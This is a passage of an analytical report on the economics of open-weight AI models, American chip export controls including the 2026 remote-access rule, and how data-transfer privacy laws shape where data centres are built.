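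Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and expects to sell a thousand trillion tokens. To recover the money, it has to earn $1 per million tokens above its running costs. A host with a free copy doesn't have to recover that $1 billion, so it can charge less. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear that capable open models will turn AI models into a commodity and destroy the leading companies' margins.

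Moonshot's revenue suggests that publishing weights doesn't have to ruin a developer. 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company's annualised revenue had passed $1 billion by August. But Moonshot also protected its sales by selling access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights and by restricting large hosts in its K3 licence.

Security is another reason to keep weights private. A company that runs its own model can block a customer or withdraw the model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the model. This lowered its score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (PyTorchKR, 2026). The model still has considerable hacking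 ability, and Moonshot can't monitor how people use it on their own machines.

A company can keep a model's weights secret, but rivals can still copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this with Claude. The researchers estimate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. That is about 400 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token, a quarter of the size of Kimi's files. About 4 billion tokens have been enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

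Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that training on another model's answers can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold. A frontier company can keep its best models for itself or selected customers, so rivals have no answers from them to copy.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

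| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap at publication understates how far behind open-weight models are, because it is usually smallest then. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It still led the open-weight models with a score of 337, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published it and about 195 days behind when its successor arrived 100 days later. Someone who relied only on Kimi's published weights would have been almost five months behind on average over that period. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

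Other estimates fall in the same range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models trail closed ones by an average of about four months on Epoch AI's index. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, also calculated a gap of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The length of the longest task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

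For open models, Mozilla puts the doubling time at 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Raschka's figures give little support for this projection, because the gap at publication has risen and fallen since 2024 without a clear trend.

The gap also depends on the test. Willison reports that Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on its general index in October, ahead of several closed models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58. But PyTorchKR reports that it scored 31.5 on ProgramBench, which involves rebuilding whole programs, while a closed model scored 65.0. On difficult academic questions without tools, the scores were 39.4 and 65.8. Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions with AI agents, placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models but 13th overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

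Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers are unlikely to overtake the frontier while they have about a tenth of the leading companies' compute. Good researchers and efficient methods help, but the leading companies have those too, and can learn from open models as easily as open developers can learn from the leading companies.

### Who runs open-weight models

Most people who use a model of Kimi's size rent access to it. Independent hosts of K3 include Parasail (2026), Runpod and Umans (*Kimi K3 from day zero*). The combined market for independent hosts is already large. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processed over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume may have grown since.

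Customers can buy answers from a host or rent the chips and run the model themselves.

| Supplier | Model | What the customer buys | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | K3 | Answers | $3 per million tokens read, $15 generated |
| Moonshot | K3.1 Pro | Answers | $2 read, $10 generated |
| Moonshot | K3.1 Pro Highspeed | Answers at 2–3 times the speed | $4 read, $20 generated |
| Runpod | K3 | Eight B300 chips | About $72 an hour |
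| Hyperstack | K3 | 32 H100 chips | $64 an hour |

Open weights let customers leave a supplier without changing models. A customer who rents chips can also retrain the model, which Runpod's shared service doesn't allow. But open weights don't guarantee a low price. The open-weight K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol.

Publishing the weights also lets outsiders make the model cheaper to run. In July, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reported a top speed of 370 tokens per second for one user on 16 GB300s. By October, NVIDIA's engineers had helped raise that to 842, though the tests may have differed. Huawei has adapted software to run K3.1 Pro on its own chips, so buyers don't depend entirely on NVIDIA.

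Moonshot keeps some control over the biggest hosts. K3.1 Pro has its own licence, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's download page. The licence that Moonshot AI wrote for K3 lets anyone use, change and sell copies of the model, with two main conditions:

- A company that sells access to AI models, and whose group has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months, must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.
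- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition applies to companies that use the model only internally or get it through Moonshot's certified partners, so a bank of any size can run K3 for its own staff without asking Moonshot. A host that spent all its revenue on Runpod's machines could rent only about 30 before reaching the $20 million limit. Even at 10 cents per million tokens, Fireworks would take in $20 million in five days. The limit counts revenue across the whole corporate group, so it also applies to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The licence therefore lets small hosts compete freely but allows Moonshot to negotiate with the larger hosts most able to take its customers.

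Many hosts also don't own their machines. Umans, which has no partnership with Moonshot, runs K3 partly on chips rented from Amazon. If ten hosts of equal size offered a model and all rented their chips in equal amounts from the same two cloud companies, the Herfindahl index would be 0.1 by host and 0.5 by chip owner. Customers could choose among ten hosts, but either cloud company could disrupt half the supply.

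### Small models on personal devices

A model that runs on a person's own laptop or phone needs no host. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) think that demand for data centres may fall as more AI moves onto such devices. They point out that the leading Chinese developers are making capable models smaller, that enthusiasts already shrink open-weight models to fit their own computers, and that Apple and Google support models that run on phones. They compare today's data-centre construction boom with the fibre-optic bubble of the early 2000s.

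If they are right, control could become much more dispersed. Once a model is on someone's laptop, no supplier can raise its price, read the user's questions or switch it off. The model also works without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even where there is no signal.

Memory is the main limit on the size of model a laptop can run. A laptop with 32 gigabytes can hold a model with about 30 billion weights at 4 bits each and still run other programs. K3.1 Pro's files are almost 50 times the size of that laptop's memory. The laptop could read the active weights from its disk as needed, but each token uses 104 billion of them, which take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A fast disk that reads 7 gigabytes per second would take over 7 seconds per token, so a 1,000-word reply would take more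 than two and a half hours.

The largest open-weight models are too big for a single desktop machine, even a specialised one. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn’t Enough* (2026) explains how to run GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on two linked DGX Stations, powerful computers that fit beside a desk. PyTorchKR's *GPU 한 장에 안 들어가는 GLM-5.3 753B 모델을 DGX Station 2대에 나눠* (2026) gives the size of the compressed model as 464 gigabytes, while the main chip in each machine has 252 gigabytes of fast memory. Together the two machines produced 608 tokens per second for 16 simultaneous requests, but only 385 for 32. This setup would suit a small office, but the model is still far too large for a phone.

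Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, but the small model keeps some abilities much better than others. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its answers. In the table, MATH and AIME are sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME is harder), and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The memory figures assume 4 bits per weight.

| Model | Memory for weights | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
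|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) | 336 GB | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion weights | 16 GB | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion weights | 7 GB | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion weights | 3.5 GB | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.75 GB | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The version with 7 billion weights, small enough for many phones, loses less than 5 points on the easier mathematics but more than 20 on each of the harder tests. These models date from early 2025, and both small and large models have improved since. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. A model that fits on the 32-gigabyte laptop has about a hundredth of K3.1 Pro's total weights, but more than a quarter as many as K3.1 Pro uses for each token.

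Personal devices are even less suited to long agent tasks. Suppose an agent generates 2 million tokens while writing a program. At 20 tokens per second, a laptop would need 28 hours, plus time to read files and earlier results. Moonshot would charge $20 for the same output, and 16 GB300s could generate it in 40 minutes. Agents can be expensive on rented chips too. 虎嗅网 reports that some users of K3.1 Pro reached their usage limit with a single 3D-modelling task. It also found that, at off-peak times, K3.1 Pro costs 16 times as much per token as two smaller Chinese models. Many users may therefore choose a smaller model without running it at home.

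Personal devices could therefore take over many everyday requests while the most demanding work stays in data centres. Apple and Google would also influence which models run well on phones. Schneier and Sanders call for limits on corporate influence, a tax on AI computation and publicly controlled AI, rather than relying on devices to solve concentrated power.

### The few developers who publish

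Hosts and device owners depend on developers continuing to publish good models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases since 2023, from eight developers. Of the four released in 2026, three came from Z.ai and one from Moonshot. The list is one researcher's selection and predates Amazon's Ergo, but it shows how few companies supply the models that hosts compete to run.

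Any company that publishes its models' weights can stop doing so. Alibaba was one of the best-known open-weight developers, but in November 2026 it launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026, Epoch AI had described reports that Meta's next model would be closed, though Meta said it planned to release open versions eventually. Companies can also start publishing weights, as Baidu did after DeepSeek's success with R1.

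*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that China is encouraging its companies to give away efficient models because wide use may bring national influence. If so, the supply of these models depends partly on a government strategy that could change. The essay favours public development instead. In Switzerland, universities, research funders and supercomputing centres built an open model called Apertus. Public funding makes such a project less dependent on sales, but it would need far more compute to replace Chinese models such as Kimi or GLM.

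If every developer stopped publishing weights, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but those models would quickly fall behind. The longest task closed models can handle is now 1.7 times as long as the longest open-weight models can handle. At the rate of growth Mozilla estimates for closed models, it would be about 8 times as long within a year. Hosts could still compete on price to run the old models, but customers who needed newer ones would have to accept the terms set by the owners of those models.

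## American export controls on chips and remote computing

Moonshot can send its weights almost anywhere in minutes, but it can't freely buy the chips to train its next model. American law restricts which AI chips companies may ship to China. Since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted how much computing power data centres elsewhere may supply to Chinese companies.

These laws can add far more to the cost of moving chips than freight does. A 100-megawatt data centre has room for fewer than 750 of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, and flying them there costs under $4 million at the average rate. If a licence application delayed the opening by three months, the loss would be about $178 million, based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures. A refusal would bar the shipment altogether. The cost these laws add also depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, whereas freight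 costs the same for every customer on a route.

### The chip rules of 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022. BIS said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. The rules also cover foreign products that depend on American technology, because NVIDIA's most advanced chips came from factories in Taiwan.

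BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rules restricted chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded by selling China the A800, which computed as fast as the restricted A100 but had slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400, but its fast memory made it better at inference than one would expect from its TPP.

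In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. A ban on finished chips alone would protect Chinese chipmakers from NVIDIA, much as expensive transport protects any local producer. Restricting their access to equipment and memory makes it harder for them to use that protection to build a rival industry.

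### The diffusion rule and closed weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into tiers, with few restrictions for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could import. Large American cloud companies could get a general permit to build abroad, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of close allies. The rule would have limited how widely a company could spread its sites, even if electricity or land was cheaper elsewhere.

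The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. That threshold is 40 times the planned size of the Marin training run. Published weights were exempt. Sending a terabyte of weights to another continent costs about $50 and involves no physical shipment that customs could inspect, so the control would mainly have limited where law-abiding developers could keep copies and would have done less to prevent theft.

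BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The withdrawal also removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Sales to China in 2025 and 2026

Policy on finished chips changed direction twice in 2025. In April the Trump administration required NVIDIA to get a licence to sell the H20 to China. In the summer it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The government's share of a $30,000 sale would be $7,500, while air freight for the chip is about $100.

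The official text in the Federal Register (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, a group that includes the H200. The conditions are strict:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
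- The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The new policy applied only to chips sent from the United States to sites in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of importing H200s to Shanghai than of installing its own in Malaysia, even though it could rent the same chips there.

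### How Chinese companies rented chips abroad

The rental option existed because BIS's export rules covered shipping a machine abroad or sending someone controlled software, but not letting a foreign customer run programs on a machine that stayed where it was. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces BIS's position that remote computing was not an export to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

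For training, a rented chip in Malaysia is almost as useful to a Chinese developer as one in Shanghai. At Microsoft Azure's list prices for data leaving North America, sending out 50 terabytes of data and copying a terabyte of finished weights home would cost under $3,000. The controls stopped the chips from reaching China but did not stop Chinese developers from copying home the weights trained on them.

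Large Chinese companies have used chips in data centres abroad. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated NVIDIA chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents chips in Norway and Iceland from the British company Nscale, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Faisal's *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (2026). Faisal adds that Nscale's biggest customer once provided 73% of its revenue. Moonshot also rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers.

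The chip restrictions therefore changed where Chinese companies did their computing more than who controlled the models. Computing that might have been done in China moved to other countries, but Alibaba and ByteDance still owned the weights they trained there.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) described the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. The legal text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), regulates the supply of chips to data centres rather than the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides applications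 case by case.

The same requirement applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served them when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions", so the immediate risk is that they could be blocked from buying more chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s or a few hundred of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. With 16-bit numbers, that is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A site that averaged 40% of that speed would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, roughly the planned size of the Marin run. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 39 such sites to finish in the same time. The limit therefore rules out frontier training at a single unlicensed site but allows smaller runs and a good deal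 of inference. With Hyperstack's arrangement of 32 chips per copy, 760 chips could run more than 20 copies of Kimi K3.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to be passed on. American companies are exempt, but Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that they must file monthly reports in return. The table shows how the rules treat different users in two countries.

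| User of the chips | Site in Malaysia | Site in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company that owns them | Licence, presumed refused | Licence, presumed refused |
| Chinese company renting more than 12 million TPP | Licence, case by case | Licence, case by case |
| American company | No licence, but reports | No licence |
| Local company with no Chinese customers | Licence | No licence |

In Malaysia the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones that is unrelated to the cost of land, power or cables. The number of sites in South-East Asia could stay the same while American companies come to own or fill more of them. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of a B300 chip fell by 7% in the weeks after the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, which fits a loss of Chinese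 customers but could have other causes. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) says the limits on serving Chinese companies may affect Thailand's data-centre plans too.

### What the rule leaves open

A developer might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of several suppliers and combining them with a method like DiLoCo, which needs little communication between sites. BIS counts linked data centres as one. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is unclear whether this covers unrelated suppliers whose only connection is a customer who exchanges updates between them every hour or so. A frontier run would need dozens of suppliers in any case, and each would have to check its customer's parent company.

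These checks are another weak point, because the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate indirect ownership, but a customer with skilled lawyers may be able to hide it.

Recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on TikTok, don't need a licence. The same chips can train a language model, so someone has to check what ByteDance does with them. The rule also lets BIS approve rentals. A generous licensing policy would preserve much of the old arrangement, while a strict one would end it for large customers.

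The law on past rentals is also unsettled. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Wiley concludes that the rule greatly narrows the 2009 opinion but doesn't entirely overturn it. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

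Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes Scott's endorsement as the last approval the measures needed before joining the final package. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released that package and Congress had not voted on it.

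The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes it will refuse such sales, so the ban would change little at first. But a future deal like the one for the H200 would then require a change in the law, whereas today the administration can rewrite its own rules.

### Effects on Chinese computing and models

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Those two shares alone give a country-level Herfindahl index of 0.585. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's AI computing. They also counted machines by location, so chips that Alibaba rented in Malaysia would not count toward China's share.

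Despite this disadvantage, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models when Moonshot published its weights. Cheap access to chips abroad may help explain this, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) may too.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, says Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, could arrive in mid-2027. Longer gaps would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model started as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose every model is 64 days behind the frontier at release and falls one more day behind each day until its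 successor appears. Moonshot's best model would then be about five months behind on average with six months between releases, and about eight months behind with a year between them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, similarly gives a lag of up to nine months. With less computing, each model might also start further behind.

The forecast comes from people close to a company the rule would hurt, and it assumes a complete loss of access that hasn't happened. Other delays have several causes. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, performs as well as models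 three or four times its size. Developers with scarce computing have a strong reason to make smaller models perform well.

### Chinese chips and their use of electricity

China can replace some of the missing chips with its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

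Chinese-made chips use more electricity for the same work, mainly because Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced manufacturing equipment. A processor computes by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch uses energy roughly proportional to C × V², where C is the electrical charge the circuit stores per volt and V is the voltage. More advanced factories make smaller transistors, which lower both C and V. Lowering the voltage by 10% cuts the energy by 19% if C stays the same.

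In 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, compared Huawei's largest system with one of NVIDIA's racks. Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more than five times as many.

| System | Chips | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Power | Watts per trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300,000 | 559 kW | 1.9 |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180,000 | 145 kW | 0.8 |

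Huawei's system is faster overall than NVIDIA's rack but needs about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. To match a one-gigawatt site full of NVIDIA racks, a Chinese company would need about 2.3 gigawatts. That would be a serious obstacle in a place like Northern Virginia, but less of one where power is plentiful. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, electricity costs less than 5% of a data centre's annual revenue, so using 2.3 times as much at the same price would raise that share to less than 12%.

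The number of chips is the tighter limit. At the speeds in the table, 600,000 of Huawei's chips would equal about 2,600 NVIDIA racks, which together draw less than 0.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to draw 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Other Chinese companies make AI chips, and Huawei's plans may have changed since, but Chinese output would have to grow many times over to close the gap.

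### Fewer frontier developers or a second centre

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that well-enforced controls could keep the most powerful AI in the hands of the United States and its allies. He expected such systems to need millions of chips, and thought the world would have two leading AI powers if China could get that many and one, at least for a while, if it couldn't. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit if he were right. BIS similarly says the November rule will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips.

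In May 2025, Jensen Huang, who led NVIDIA until November 2026, called the controls a failure. He said that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95% to 50% in four years, and that the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. In his view, the controls were creating a second centre of AI with its own hardware. The controls reduce NVIDIA's sales, so Huang had an interest in the matter.

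In the core-periphery model, production stays in both regions when transport is very expensive. This fits Huang's argument if China can make enough competitive chips. If it can't, the controls work as Amodei hopes. Both could also be right about different periods, because Chinese developers could fall behind for several years while the country builds a chip industry that later catches up.

A second centre wouldn't necessarily give customers more choice. Suppose there are eight frontier developers of equal size, four American and four Chinese. If everyone can buy from all eight, the Herfindahl index by developer is 0.125. If laws on both sides divide the world into two markets, each customer can choose from only four, and the index in each market is 0.25.

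Rising Chinese chip production would not be enough to prove Huang right, because Beijing was trying to replace imported chips well before 2022. The timing of Chinese companies' orders for domestic chips would be better evidence. If the controls are driving the effort to replace imports, these orders should have slowed after the United States allowed H200 sales in January 2026, and should speed up after the November rule. Pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips regardless of the controls would make this pattern harder to see.

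Frontier models trained entirely on Chinese chips would be stronger evidence of a second centre, provided the gap did not grow. Amodei's view would gain support if the gap kept widening after the February 2027 deadline and fewer Chinese developers released models near the frontier. Researchers would still have to separate the rule's effect from that of the defences against distillation, which they could do by comparing Moonshot, which relies on overseas suppliers, with Chinese developers that train at home. All face the same defences, but only those that rent abroad would lose computing power under the rule.

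## Laws that restrict sending personal data abroad

Privacy laws restrict sending personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, abroad. When a bank in Munich uses a model in Texas to assess a customer's loan application, these laws can restrict the transfer even though transmitting the data costs a fraction of a cent. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) cites a count of 172 countries and autonomous regions with rules on such transfers by 2024. Its own results suggest that strict rules bring more data centres to some of the countries that adopt them, but there is much less reason to think that the rules increase the number of data centre owners.

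### From safeguards to government approval

Kässi and Lehdonvirta rank each country's main privacy law on a scale from 0 to 6 that OECD researchers developed.

| Level | Rule for sending personal data abroad | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No general rule for private companies | United States |
| 1 | Companies may send data freely but are liable for misuse | Canada, India |
| 2 | The sender judges whether the recipient protects the data adequately | Australia, South Africa |
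| 3 | A public authority lists adequate countries; other transfers need consent or a contract | Japan |
| 4 | As level 3, but the sender stays responsible for what the recipient does | EU, Britain |
| 5 | Transfers to countries not on the list need a regulator's approval | Russia, Turkey |
| 6 | All transfers need government authorisation, or data must stay in the country | China, Egypt |

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, personal data can go freely to any country the European Commission has approved. For other destinations, the sender usually signs a standard contract with the recipient. The sender must also make sure that the data will have "essentially equivalent" protection there, and remains liable if the recipient breaks the rules. A company in Germany can use a data centre in Finland without these steps because both countries are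 in the EU.

China's 2021 law gives companies fewer options. To send personal data abroad, a company must pass a government security assessment, get an official certificate, sign a standard contract written by the regulator or meet some other official condition. It also needs the consent of the people concerned. Operators of critical infrastructure must store personal data in China. The government controls every route, although the standard contract means that not every transfer needs case-by-case approval.

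Legal work makes remote computing more expensive, but unlike freight, its cost hardly depends on distance or volume. If the contracts and audits cost $100,000 a year, they add 50% to the bill of a company that spends $200,000 a year on computing abroad, but only 0.5% to the bill of one that spends $20 million. A small company is therefore more likely to give up on the foreign supplier or do less computing.

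### Data-centre openings in 158 countries

Kässi and Lehdonvirta counted data-centre openings, minus closures, in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. By 2024, 71 of these countries had adopted a law at level 4 or above. They used an event study, which compares the change in openings after a country adopts a law with the change over the same years in countries that haven't adopted one. For example, if openings rise from 4 to 6 a year in the adopting country and from 2 to 2.7 in the others, the estimated effect is 2 − 0.7 = 1.3 openings a year.

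The table shows the study's results for all countries, and separately for those above and below the middle of each ranking. The 95% intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Countries | Openings per year before the law | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | +0.7 | −1.2 to 2.6 |
| More consumer-facing industries | 4.0 | +1.3 | 0.02 to 2.6 |
| Less consumer-facing industries | 2.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 to 0.6 |
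| Larger economies | 4.8 | +1.0 | −0.1 to 2.2 |
| Smaller economies | 0.04 | 0.0 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Larger populations | 4.7 | +1.1 | −1.8 to 4.1 |
| Smaller populations | 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.2 to 0.5 |

The average effect is positive, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a fall. The clearest increase, about one-third, is in countries whose industries sell more directly to consumers. Kässi and Lehdonvirta assume that these industries handle more personal data, so a transfer law affects more of their work. They estimate that without the laws, these countries would have had about 22% fewer data centres by 2024, and all adopting countries together 15% fewer.

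Even the clearest result, the one for consumer-facing countries, depends on the statistical method. The researchers tested six groups, which made it more likely that one would show an effect by chance. After they corrected for this, the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.18). It became significant again (p = 0.001) when they capped the most extreme values, which suggests that a few countries with very large swings in openings were hiding a real pattern.

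The study also estimates that new capacity in consumer-facing countries rose by 79 megawatts a year after the laws, from an average of 17. That increase looks too large, because it implies about 60 megawatts for each of the 1.3 extra sites opened a year, compared with about 4 megawatts per site before the laws. The capacity data come from a different database, which lists each site's latest size instead of its size when it opened.

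### Whether the laws caused the openings

A country might pass a privacy law as part of a wider plan to build up its digital economy, and the rest of the plan might attract the data centres. Before the laws passed, data centre openings followed much the same path in adopting countries as elsewhere, which is evidence against a boom already being under way.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta used cryptocurrency mines as another check, because they need electricity and buildings like other data centres but don't process personal data. If general support for data centres explained the results, the number of crypto sites should have grown too, but they found no clear change. This makes cheap power or broad subsidies a less likely explanation. It does little to rule out policies that would attract only cloud companies, such as moving government records online.

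Stricter laws were also associated with larger estimated effects, as one would expect if the laws mattered, though few countries have adopted laws at level 5 or 6.

The estimate still has two problems. EU members make up more than a third of the 71 adopters, and the GDPR took effect in all of them at once, so anything else that changed across the EU around 2018 could look like an effect of the law. The comparison countries, which include the United States, may also have lost work to the adopters. If European companies moved computing home from Virginia, fewer data centres would have opened in the United States, and the estimate would count the same move twice, as a European gain and an American loss. The researchers found no sign that neighbouring countries lost data centres, but that test can't detect a shift across the Atlantic. They think such long-distance shifts are unlikely because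 of latency, but latency matters less for AI requests that take ten seconds to answer.

### How total computing can fall while domestic computing rises

Earlier models treated privacy laws as a tax on using data, which would reduce computing everywhere. Kässi and Lehdonvirta instead treat a transfer law as a quota: companies must do at least a share s of their computing at home. If a unit of computing costs r abroad and h at home, the average price p is:

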